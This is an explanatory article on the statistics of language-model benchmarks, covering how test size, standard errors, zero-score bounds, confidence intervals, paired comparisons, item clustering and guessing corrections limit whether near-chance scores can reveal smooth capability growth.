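# Test-set size and measurement resolution near chance level: can more test items reveal smooth improvement in accuracy?

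## What a test score measures and what limits its resolution

Developers test a language model by giving it a list of questions or tasks, marking each answer right or wrong, and reporting the share it got right. A capability curve plots that share for a series of models, from small to large. The horizontal axis is usually the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) or the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOPs). Many of these curves rise steadily. Others stay flat at zero, or at the score expected from guessing, until one of the larger models suddenly scores well. The smaller models may lack the ability altogether, or they may have a little of it that grows with size, but the test has too few questions to show the growth. In the second case, a longer test would show a gradual rise instead of a jump.

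*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of examples of the pattern. One is the arithmetic task in BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tests. The task consists of three-digit additions and subtractions and two-digit multiplications. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then their scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern, with the rise at 68 billion. The paper defines an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Plotted against scale, performance stays near random up to some threshold and is well above random after it. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and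 Kasneci, 2025), academic papers use this definition most.

The definition concerns abilities, but the evidence consists of scores, and a model can score zero whether it lacks an ability or has it only very weakly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed the jumps in scores mainly to marking rules such as exact match, which accepts an answer only if every part is right, and secondarily to test sets too small to estimate how well the smaller models do. They reported that even the small GPT-3 models scored above chance when tested on more arithmetic items. According to Berti and colleagues, the field's central dispute is still whether the jumps are real or artefacts of measurement.

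Whether more test items can reveal smooth improvement determines how much warning people get of dangerous capabilities. If small models show a measurable trace of an ability, a developer can extrapolate from it before training a larger model. Otherwise, the first evidence comes only when the larger model is finished. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that even developers often find it difficult to predict how and why models acquire new capabilities. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, describes a recent case. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network, while the two later models, with their safeguards switched off, did so in every completed run.

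### From score to success probability

An item is one test question or task, marked right or wrong. It can be as small as an addition problem or as large as breaking into a simulated network. A rollout is one answer that a model gives to one item. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so one rollout can be right and another wrong on the same item.

The items in a test represent a larger population. For sums of two three-digit numbers, this population actually exists and consists of 810,000 ordered pairs. For a hand-written exam, it is an idealisation, which Miller (2024) adopts explicitly in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* by treating the questions as random draws from an unseen and infinite "super-population". This lets one ask about the underlying skill instead of the particular questions. The success probability, p, is the true chance that a model gets an item from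 this population right. Accuracy is the share of the test's items that the model got right, and it estimates p.

Chance level is the accuracy expected from guessing at random. It is near 0% when the model must write its own answer and 25% when it picks one of four options. "Near-random" in the definition of emergence means near this level. A model can also score below chance. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, saw small models score close to 0% on a four-option test because they did not give their answers in the required format.

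Suppose now that a test has n items, drawn independently, and that the model answers each one once. The number of right answers, k, then follows the binomial distribution, the same one that governs the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin:

P(k right) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

On average the measured accuracy equals p. The typical distance between the two is the standard error:

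SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Differences in difficulty between items do not matter here. As long as each item is drawn independently from the population, the model's chance of answering it correctly is p before we know which item was drawn.

Take a test of 20 items. Its scores can only move in steps of 5 percentage points. Give it to two models, one with a success probability of 5% and another, twice as able, with 10%. The standard errors are 4.9 and 6.7 points, about as large as the quantities themselves, and the binomial formula gives these chances for each score:

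| Measured accuracy | Model with p = 5% | Model with p = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36% | 12% |
| 5% | 38% | 27% |
| 10% | 19% | 29% |
| 15% | 6% | 19% |
| 20% or more | 2% | 13% |

If each model is tested on its own draw of 20 items, the weaker one scores at least as high as the stronger one nearly 40% of the time, so a doubling of ability can look like no change or a decline.

Adding items reduces the standard error slowly. Because n is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many items. The product p(1 − p) is largest at 50% and shrinks towards both ends of the scale, so the standard error at a low success probability is fairly small in percentage points but large relative to the probability itself. At a success probability of 1%, for example, 20 items give a standard error of 2.2 points, more than twice the value being measured. Since p is unknown in practice,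 analysts use the measured accuracy instead. This works in the middle of the scale but fails at a score of exactly 0%, where the formula gives a standard error of zero. That would mean a model that failed 20 items was certain to fail every other item too.

Questions on many tests are not independent, because several come from the same source and a model that misreads the source tends to miss them all. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, Miller found that allowing for this grouping made the standard error about three times as large. By that measure, the 9,622 questions carry about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. A test lengthened by rewording its existing questions should likewise carry much less information than one with the same number of independent questions.

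### Two meanings of "resolution"

Both sides of the emergence debate talk about the resolution of a test, and they use the word for two different quantities.

Schaeffer and colleagues write that resolution is "set by 1/test dataset size". This is the step size, the smallest possible change in a measured score: 5 points for 20 items, 0.1 points for 1,000. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, treat a test as a measurement of the real probability of completing a task, and define resolution as "the smallest probability difference that the evaluation strategy can detect". That is a detection limit, and it depends on scatter as well as on step size. It also needs a convention about error rates, since any difference, however small, will show up now and then by luck. The usual convention accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference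 where none exists and asks for an 80% chance of noticing a real one. For two models with success probabilities near p, each tested on its own n items, this gives roughly

detection limit ≈ 2.8 × √( 2p(1 − p) / n )

where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% risk, and 0.84, for the 80% chance.

HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 Python programming problems, has a step size of 0.6 points, but the difference needed to tell two models apart is much larger. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates that two models with around 50% accuracy must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. If their true difference is 11 points, the measured difference will be significant only about half the time. For an 80% chance, the true difference has to be about 15 points, or 25 steps. A two-point gap on HumanEval is several steps wide but, on this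 kind of comparison, is very weak evidence that the models differ.

At 50% accuracy, the two quantities also respond differently to extra items:

| Items | Step size (points) | Detection limit at 50% accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 20 |
| 164 | 0.6 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 2 |

Going from 100 items to 10,000 makes the steps a hundred times finer and the detection limit only ten times lower.

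There are cheaper ways to lower the limit than adding items. If both models answer the same 164 problems and the analyst compares them problem by problem, the difference needed for significance falls from 11 points to 8 in Wang's calculation, because part of the luck of the draw affects both models alike and cancels. Averaging many answers to each problem as well brings it down to between 2 and 4. Miller gives the number of items that such a same-items comparison needs:

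n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

Here δ is the difference to be detected, and V is the variance across items of the gap between the two models' scores. If V is 1/9, an invented but plausible value, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points requires 969 items.

When accuracy is close to zero, the step size and the detection limit are similar. Scatter is small there, and a weak model goes undetected mostly because no score between 0 and 1/n is possible. Both quantities shrink in inverse proportion to n, so 1/n is a reasonable shorthand for the smallest accuracy a test can detect near zero, but it becomes misleading at higher scores.

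### Four sources of scatter in a capability curve

A capability curve joins several measured points. Its shape depends partly on luck and on choices unrelated to ability: the sample of test items, the answers the models happened to give, the random seed for each training run, and the number of model sizes tested.

The selection of test questions affects the score even of a model that always gives the same answer to the same question. Wang imagines 100 true-or-false questions, of which model A always gets 50 right and model B always gets 52. Repeating the test would reproduce the two-point gap exactly, so only more or different questions can show whether the gap depends on the selection. On another 100 questions of the same kind, each model's number of correct answers would typically shift by about five, so the gap is no evidence that B is better.

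The sampling of answers adds its own scatter. Miller splits the variance of a measured accuracy into two parts:

variance = (variance between items + average variance within an item) / n

Variance between items comes from differences in their difficulty, and variance within an item comes from the model answering differently on different occasions. If the model's chance of solving an item is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the two parts are 1/12 and 1/6, so answer sampling accounts for two thirds of the total. Adding new items reduces the contribution of both parts to the variance of the score, because their sum is divided by the number of items, n. Asking the old items again reduces only the contribution from within items. An accuracy of 1% in a weak model can mean that it solves every item one time in a hundred, or that it always solves one item in a hundred and never the rest.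 It is hard to tell which part of the variance dominates, because a test with one answer per item gives the same scores in both cases.

AISI's network test is at the far end of this range, with a single item and a handful of rollouts. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. More runs would give a more precise estimate of each model's success rate on this network, but wouldn't show how it would do on another. A dozen runs are also too few to show that a model can't succeed, because a model with a 5% chance per run would fail all twelve more often than not.

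The training seed sets the random starting point of a training run, and two models of the same size and design can differ because of it. *Signal and Noise* (2025) measures this variation by training several models that are identical except for the seed and taking the standard deviation of their final scores. Zhao and colleagues found that on some tasks the seed determines whether a model learns the skill at all, and *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that the point in a run at which a model learns is also random. Most published curves show a single training run at each size. Adding test items measures that one model more precisely but gives no information about models trained with other seeds.

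The number of model sizes tested limits how much detail an accuracy curve can show. Schaeffer and colleagues list too few large models as a separate cause of apparent jumps, alongside the marking rule and the small test set. The Delphi models, which researchers built to study scale, are unusually thorough, covering twelve compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs with three seeds at every budget except the largest, which has one. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tested them on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and collected 64 answers per problem from each model. Accuracy stayed at the noise floor until 10²² FLOPs and reached 25.9% at 10²³. The rise falls within the last tenfold increase in compute, and the 25.9% comes from a single trained model. Thousands more problems would make each score more precise, but only training more models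 at budgets between these two could show how accuracy rises between them.

Anyone with a jumpy curve can therefore make a rough check before writing new items. Wang found that when two models answer the same items once each, the standard error of their difference is usually close to √(p(1 − p)/n), the standard error of a single score. With 1,000 items at 50% accuracy, that is 1.6 points. A 2-point dip between neighbouring models may well vanish in a longer test, but an 8-point dip almost certainly will not, and the money would be better spent on a second training run at that model size.

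## Scores at or near zero: what they rule out and how many items to add

At a measured accuracy of zero this check breaks down, because √(p(1 − p)/n) is then zero too and even a single success looks like a significant rise. The binomial distribution gives a better answer. A model with success probability p fails any one item with probability 1 − p, so it fails all n independent items of a test with probability

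P(no successes) = (1 − p)ⁿ

On a 100-item free-response test, where guessing earns almost nothing, a model with a success probability of 0.3% per item scores zero 74% of the time. A model at 1% scores zero 37% of the time, and a model at 3% does so 5% of the time. A score of zero is therefore good evidence that a model's success probability is below 3%, but almost no evidence that it is below 0.3%.

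### What a score of zero rules out

The usual way to put a limit on p is to find the success probability at which a zero score would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 items this is 2.95%. Statisticians call it a one-sided 95% upper bound. There is no lower bound above zero, because a model with no successes may have a true accuracy of zero. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the upper bound is roughly 3/n. This is the "rule of three", which medical researchers use when a drug trial records no cases of a side effect. The approximation works well for about 30 items or more. For 12 items it gives 25%, while the exact bound is 22%.

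| Items, all failed | Success probabilities still open | Chance that a model with p = 0.3% scores zero |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | up to 13.9% | 94% |
| 100 | up to 2.95% | 74% |
| 300 | up to 0.99% | 41% |
| 1,000 | up to 0.30% | 5% |
| 10,000 | up to 0.03% | practically none |

Models can improve a lot while still scoring zero on a test. Suppose three models of increasing size have success probabilities of 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% on each item. On a 100-item test, there is about a one-in-three chance that all three score zero, which would make the capability curve flat even though the success probability rose a hundredfold.

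Solving the same equation for n gives the number of items at which a model has a 95% chance of at least one success:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

If a model has a 1% chance of answering each item correctly, a test needs 299 items to have a 95% chance of recording at least one success. At 0.3%, it needs about 1,000. For an 80% chance, it needs about 1.6/p items, where p is the probability of success on each item. With 1/p items, the expected number of successes is one, but the model still scores zero about 37% of the time.

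When a curve is flat near zero, the number of items worth adding depends on the accuracy that a smooth curve would predict there, so it can be worked out before paying for more items. Suppose that extending the larger models' scores smoothly downwards predicts 0.3% accuracy for a smaller model. That model would have a 74% chance of scoring zero on 100 items, so a zero barely counts against the smooth curve. On 1,000 items the chance would be only 5%, so a zero would count heavily against it. If nobody can say what accuracy the smooth curve predicts, no number of zeros will refute it.

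Using a zero score to tell two small success probabilities apart is even harder. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of a safety test with 520 prompts, where a "success" is a harmful output. A model that produces harmful outputs on 0.1% of prompts scores zero 59% of the time, and one that does so on 0.05% scores zero 77% of the time. The ratio of the first probability to the second is 0.77, so a zero score barely favours the lower rate. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is about 0.07, so a zero score is strong evidence for the lower rate.

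### Error bars at 0%

Most published error bars are the measured accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This method relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent results approach a bell curve. The standard error is calculated from the scores themselves, so the bar has no width at 0% or 100%. Bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the results at random, has the same problem, because every resample of 100 failures is also 100 failures. With a few successes, the bar has some width but extends below zero. On 100 items, this happens for any score from 1% to 3%.

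Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found both faults in real results in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. One of their examples is a 20-question task in which models spell out strings by calling a separate tool for each of the 26 letters. Some of the CLT error bars for this task had zero width, and others extended outside the range from 0 to 100%.

They compare three alternatives. Wilson's interval, from 1927, keeps every value of p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured accuracy, using the standard error at that p instead of the one at the measured accuracy. With a for the measured accuracy and z = 1.96, its limits are

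[ a + z²/2n ± z √( a(1 − a)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

and at a score of zero they are 0 and z²/(n + z²). The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, works directly with the binomial distribution and keeps every p under which a result as extreme as the observed one has at least a 2.5% chance. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, here the assumption that every p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After k successes in n items, the probabilities for p follow a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution, and the interval covers its middle 95%.

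| Method (95%, two-sided) | 0 of 20 | 0 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0% | −0.95% to 2.95% |
| Wilson | 0% to 16.1% | 0% to 3.70% | 0.18% to 5.45% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 16.8% | 0% to 3.62% | 0.03% to 5.45% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.12% to 16.1% | 0.03% to 3.59% | 0.24% to 5.39% |

The two-sided upper limits for 0 of 100 are higher than the one-sided bound of 2.95% because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% error at each end, while the one-sided bound allows all 5% at the upper end.

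Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with known true accuracies to measure how often each type of interval contains the true value. They drew 100 success probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1, and for each one generated 200 sets of results at each of four test sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. Nominal 95% CLT intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time at 100 items and less often on smaller tests. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% at every size. Clopper–Pearson intervals contained the true value more than 95% of the time, so they were wider than necessary, and the paper recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran separate simulations for tests of 15 to 100 items and also recommends Wilson intervals for a single accuracy.

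The shortfall of 2.5 points is an average over success probabilities from 0 to 1, most of them far from 0, so the shortfall near 0 can be much larger. With 100 items and a true success probability of 0.3%, the CLT interval contains the true value only 26% of the time, because it misses whenever the score is zero. Wilson's interval contains it 96% of the time, though its coverage drops to 84% when the true probability is just below 0.18%. The Bayesian interval's lower limit after 100 failures is 0.025%, so the interval never contains the true value for a model with a success probability of 0.02%, and a careless reader could take that limit as proof of some ability.

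For a score of zero, it is sensible to report only the upper bound, calculated from the binomial formula. For 0 of 100, the Clopper–Pearson interval is slightly narrower than Wilson's, so the usual criticism that it is too wide hardly applies here.

### How many items to add

The number of items depends on what the test has to show. Seeing any success at all takes 3/p, as above. Estimating p takes far more. The standard error relative to p is

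SE / p = √( (1 − p) / (np) ) ≈ 1 / √(np)

and np is the expected number of successes, so precision near zero depends on how many successes the test collects. Twenty-five of them bring the standard error down to 20% of p, which takes about 25/p items. For a 95% interval of plus or minus 20%, the test needs about 96 successes, or 96/p items.

Telling two models apart, each on its own draw of items, with a two-sided 5% error rate and an 80% chance of detection, takes

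n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

items per model. For 0.1% against 0.2% this comes to about 23,500.

| Success probability p | At least one success, 95% chance | Standard error of 20% of p | Telling p from 2p, items per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 225 | 200 |
| 1% | 300 | 2,500 | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 25,000 | 23,500 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 250,000 | 235,000 |

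Each row needs about ten times as many items as the one above, so extending a curve down by another factor of ten in ability takes a test ten times as long. The size of the increase matters just as much. Detecting an increase from 0.1% to 0.15% takes about 78,000 items per model, while detecting one from 0.1% to 1% takes roughly 1,000. Comparing models far apart in size therefore takes far fewer items than comparing models close in size. All these numbers apply only if a model without the ability scores close to zero. A multiple-choice test on which such a model scores 25% needs many more items.

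The cost of such tests depends on where the items come from. A short program can write 25,000 addition problems in a second, but that many expert tasks would be too expensive. Bowyer and colleagues cite CUAD, a set of 510 contracts that law students annotated and experienced lawyers reviewed, at an estimated cost of around $2 million. At that price per contract, 3,000 items would cost about $12 million. The hard tests that matter for current models are also short. FrontierMath has around 300 research-level mathematics problems, so a score of zero is compatible with a success probability of up to 1%. The limit is 3.9% for MLE-bench, which has 75 machine-learning competitions, and 18% for AIME, a mathematics contest with 15 problems. For tests like these, the realistic options are to collect repeated answers to the same items or use easier versions of the tasks.

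Planning also needs a guess at p, and a pilot run is a poor source for it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a small pilot can understate the variance and so make an inadequate design look adequate. When p is near zero, a pilot may have no successes. Its sample variance is then zero, and the planning formula gives a required test size of zero items. An extrapolation from larger models, with a margin for error, is a better starting point.

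### Comparing two models on the same items

When two models answer the same items, the items that both solve or both fail give no information about which model is better, so only the items on which they disagree count. If the models are equally able, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one. The exact McNemar test calculates the probability, on that assumption, of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one.

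If two models are equally accurate, the probability that all m of their disagreements favour the same model is 2 × (1/2)ᵐ. Five disagreements give 6.3%, which misses the usual 5% threshold, and six give 3.1%. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) conclude in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* that the smallest accuracy gap a test of n items can establish at that threshold is 6/n, and that any disagreement in the other direction raises this minimum.

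Near zero, this means that a small model with no successes in 1,000 items and a larger one with five are not provably different. If the marking is correct and the answers can't realistically be guessed, the five successes prove that the larger model can sometimes do the task, but not that the smaller model is worse at it. A model needs an expected count of about 7.9 successes to have an 80% chance of getting at least six. Proving that a model with success probability p beats one that always fails therefore takes about 7.9/p items, or 7,900 at p = 0.1%.

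Two models that both score zero can also differ in true accuracy. To estimate the gap between two models on the same items, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one imaginary disagreement in each direction before calculating the interval. In simulations, it performed better in the worst cases than the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues propose, and every bootstrap interval fell short of its nominal coverage even at 100 items. For two models that each fail all of the same 100 items, the Bonett–Price interval runs from −2.7 to +2.7 points. A curve that stays at zero on 100 items is therefore compatible with true accuracy rising from almost zero to well over 2%.

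How much pairing reduces the number of items needed depends on whether the models succeed on the same items. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared the paired and unpaired formulas on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that pairing cut the number of items by a median factor of 2.15. This factor is about 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two models' results. Those models solved large and overlapping parts of each test. Two weak models with a handful of successes each may not share any, and then pairing doesn't reduce the number. But if the larger model solves twice as many items as the smaller one, including all of those the smaller one solves, telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 7,900 items instead of 23,500. The planner can't know in advance which case applies, so the unpaired number is safer.

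Misusing standard software can lead to a test about half as long as it should be. A paired test comparing models at 65% and 60% with ρ = 0.3 needs 1,028 items. Kotawala shows that users get 515 if they take the one-group figure from any of three common sources, including the program G\*Power, and multiply it by 1 − ρ. The tools aren't wrong, but their figure covers the scatter of only one model.

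Agent benchmarks, in which a model works through long tasks with tools, show how coarsely a test with few items measures accuracy. Srinivasan and Menzies analysed seven of them, using 262 runs from the public Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The last two columns below are their figures, and the third column follows from (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Still open after a zero score | Smallest provable gap, 6/n (points) | True gap needed for an 80% chance (points) |
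|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 33 | up to 8.7% | 18.2 | 22.8 |
| CORE-Bench | 45 | up to 6.4% | 13.3 | 24.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 48 | up to 6.1% | 12.5 | 20.7 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 | up to 5.8% | 12.0 | 30.2 |
| SciCode | 65 | up to 4.5% | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| GAIA | 165 | up to 1.8% | 3.6 | 13.3 |
| USACO | 307 | up to 1.0% | 2.0 | 6.6 |

On AssistantBench, the best and worst of 32 runs are 15.2 points apart, less than the smallest provable gap, so the test cannot separate any pair of them. The 80% column comes from simulations based on these agents' observed disagreements, where often each agent solved items the other missed. When one model solves nothing, all disagreements favor the other, so the required gap is smaller, about 8/n.

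### Items that are not independent

Every number so far assumes independent items, so reworded variants of one problem, or several questions on one text, count for less than their number. If the items come in clusters of m, and the results of two items in the same cluster have correlation r, the test carries as much information as

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) r)

independent items. A thousand items from 100 templates, ten variants each, count as 526 if r is 0.1 and as 182 if r is 0.5. If r is 1, they count as 100. Further variants soon stop helping, because the effective number can never exceed the number of templates divided by r. With 100 templates and r = 0.5 the ceiling is 200, whatever the length of the test.

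Real tests can have correlations this high. Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error on DROP, which has about 16 questions per passage, and this implies an r of roughly 0.5. The correlation may well be higher for a model that rarely succeeds. Such a model may have learned to solve every variant of one template while failing everything else, which would put r close to 1.

A score of zero can't be used to estimate r, because the results never vary. The standard correction for clustering sums how far the results within each cluster deviate together from the average, so it also comes out as zero. Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered tests and found that on small tests, both the plain CLT interval and the corrected one fell short of their nominal coverage. Only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success probability reached it. When every result is zero, it is more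 cautious to count templates instead of items. If a model fails all 1,000 variants of 100 templates, its accuracy is then taken to be below 3%. Claiming that it is below 0.3% requires an argument that the variants are independent.

Errors in marking can affect the whole test at once. Many benchmarks use a language model to judge free answers, and *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) splits the variance of such scores into parts that belong to the items, to the judges and to the way a particular judge treats a particular system. Only adding judges reduces the last part, however many items the test has. If a judge wrongly accepts 0.5% of a model's wrong answers, a model with no ability scores about 0.5%, and a test of 100,000 items precisely measures the judge's error. At low accuracy, false successes are easy to check because few answers are accepted. If there are 25, someone can read them all.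 Correct answers that the judge rejected are harder to find among thousands of failures, and a random sample of the failures will catch them only if they are fairly common.

### What existing benchmarks can resolve

Language tests often have too few items to support the claims people make from them. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Card and colleagues found in 2020 that many test sets in GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tasks, were too small to detect the slight improvements that papers were reporting. Practice has been slow to change. Arawjo cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics.

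Even a very long test can fail to separate models with similar scores. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) compared nine models on MMLU, an exam of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, all between 0.8 and 1.3 points, were not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The results for individual questions were not public, so Chandrahas had to treat the models as if they had answered different sets of questions. A paired test, which compares models question by question, might have separated more of them.

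Kotawala had the individual results and applied a stricter standard, asking whether each benchmark had enough items for an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one observed. There were too few items for 11 of 40 comparisons on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The same was true for 4 of the 9 gaps between neighbours among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with 12,032 questions, and for 6 of the 9 when Kotawala treated its 14 subjects as clusters. One pair of models differed by 0.46 points on the 10,042 items of HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. That gap was just significant by the large-sample version of McNemar's test but just missed significance by the exact version. HellaSwag had about half the items needed to meet the 80% standard for that gap.

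These studies rank strong models that score well above zero, but they also suggest limits to what a few thousand extra items can achieve when the curve is flat. Adding that many items can lower the upper bound on the success probability of a model that scores zero from 3% to 0.1%, which may be enough to answer the question. It will not establish the order of several weak models whose success probabilities are close together.

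Developers are meanwhile under pressure to shorten tests, because each answer costs money. Several methods choose a small subset of a benchmark that should rank models as the full benchmark would. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, tested four of these methods and two kinds of random sampling on results from hundreds of models. They counted a subset as reliable for a given accuracy gap if it put two models that far apart in the right order at least 80% of the time. With 10 items, no method met this standard on MMLU-Pro for models less than 3.5 points apart. Among 32 models with 8 billion parameters each, 51% of the pairs were too close for a 25-item subset to rank reliably. Ranking similar models reliably often took 250 items, and at that size random samples did about as well as the selection methods.

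Their standard is also lenient. Getting the order right 80% of the time requires a true gap of only 0.84 standard errors, while a significance test with an 80% chance of detecting the gap requires 2.8. For the same gap, the test needs about eleven times as many items, or nearly 2,800 instead of 250. The models in the MMLU-Pro experiment scored between 10% and 59%, so the results provide little evidence about selection near zero. A model with a success probability of 1% fails every item of a random 25-item subset 78% of the time, so a shortened test can create the flat part of a curve by itself.

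A benchmark's designers can calculate its resolution, the smallest accuracy gap it can reliably detect, before anyone interprets the ranking. *PolyRoute* (Khan and K S, 2026) reports this calculation for a test of 322 customer-support messages. The top five fine-tuned systems disagreed on 3.6% of the items on average. At a significance level of 1%, the smallest gap the test could reliably detect among them was 3.6 percentage points, but the largest gap between any two was only 2.8. In general, if two systems disagree on a share d of n items, the detection limit at the usual 5% level is about 2.8 × √(d/n). When there are very few disagreements, this formula underestimates the limit, which cannot fall below 6/n.

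A small rise above zero can be hard to interpret even when a test has enough items. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) describes a test of 2,500 expert-written questions on which the first models scored between 2.7% and 13.4%. It cautions that "small inflections close to zero accuracy are not strongly indicative of progress". Sampling error is a small part of the reason. GPT-4o scored 2.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, with standard errors of 0.3 and 0.4 points, so the gap is probably not due to which questions were sampled.

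Nobody knows what a model without the ability would score. About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice with at least five options, and blind guessing on those could add up to 4.8 percentage points to the overall score, more than either model got. The organisers also rejected questions that leading models answered correctly, which left about 13,000 questions from more than 70,000 attempts for human review. Because a model answers partly at random, some questions passed this screen only because the models were unlucky, and the same models get a few of them right on a second try. For a model that took no part in the screening, the questions it would have answered correctly by luck were never removed, so it may score slightly higher at the same level of ability. Adding another 2,500 questions chosen in the same way would shrink the error bars but leave this bias in place. To find out whether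 a rise from 3% to 4% on such a test reflects ability, an evaluator would need questions that no model had screened.

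## Multiple-choice tests: how guessing raises the number of items needed

Even one correct answer on a free-answer test is evidence of ability. But a model with no ability gets about a quarter of the items right on a four-option test, so a weak model's few real successes are hard to tell from its lucky guesses.

The usual way to separate the two is the guessing model,

p = g + (1 − g)k

where p is the success probability, g is the chance level and k now stands for the share of items the model knows. It gets those right and guesses on the rest. With four options, a model that knows 20% of the items has a success probability of 25% + 75% × 20% = 40%. Solving for k gives the correction for guessing:

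k = (p − g) / (1 − g)

Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, trace this correction to a 1924 scoring rule by Holzinger, which deducts 1/(number of options − 1) points for each wrong answer. The correction puts scores on a more meaningful scale but does not make a test more sensitive, because dividing by 1 − g increases the standard error and the gain by the same factor. Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*, simulated five-option exams in which candidates answered every item. When they adjusted the pass mark to match the scoring rule, every candidate got the same pass-or-fail result with and without deductions.

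The guessing model leaves out partial knowledge, such as ruling out two options and guessing between the others, but it can still fit well. In *ArchitectureIQ*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can predict which of several training set-ups will work best, varying the number of options from two to ten. They report that the guessing model explained at least 94% of the variance in accuracy for each of four language models. That figure is somewhat inflated because they included a trivial one-option question, which the formula always fits exactly. The best score on the three-option version was about 76%, which corresponds to a k of 64%.

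Khan, Tiwari and R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, found a different pattern in Laya, a small network that assigns a probability to each option. Its odds of being right (right answers divided by wrong ones) fell as a power of the number of wrong options, with an exponent between 0.68 and 0.88, compared with 1 for pure guessing. Under the guessing model the odds would level off, because adding options doesn't affect the items a model can answer without guessing. Laya's odds kept falling up to 24 options, so it also got items wrong on longer lists that it had got right on shorter ones. The evidence comes from one small network and synthetic texts, but it is a reason not to assume that k stays the same when a test's wrong options change.

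### How many items a gain above chance takes

Suppose that the chance level g is known exactly, and that an evaluator wants to show that a model scores above it. Only a gain matters here, so the test is one-sided: a score counts as above chance if it exceeds g by 1.645 standard errors, which a pure guesser manages 5% of the time. The 80% chance of detection adds 0.84 standard errors, as before, so the true gain d must be about 2.49 × √(g(1 − g)/n), which gives

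n ≈ 6.2 × g(1 − g) / d²

NIST's *Sample sizes required* uses the same normal approximation to derive the number of products to inspect for defects. The table applies the formula to four-option questions. Its last column shows the number of items, 3/p, that a free-answer test needs to record at least one success when guessing scores nothing.

| Gain above chance, d | Share of items known, k | Items needed, four options | Items needed when p = d and guessing scores nothing |
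|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 6.7% | 460 | 60 |
| 1 point | 1.3% | 11,600 | 300 |
| 0.1 points | 0.13% | 1,160,000 | 3,000 |

In the bottom row, guessing multiplies the number of items by almost 400. This understates the effect of guessing on the four-option test, because the free-answer figures are for a 95% chance of a success instead of 80%.

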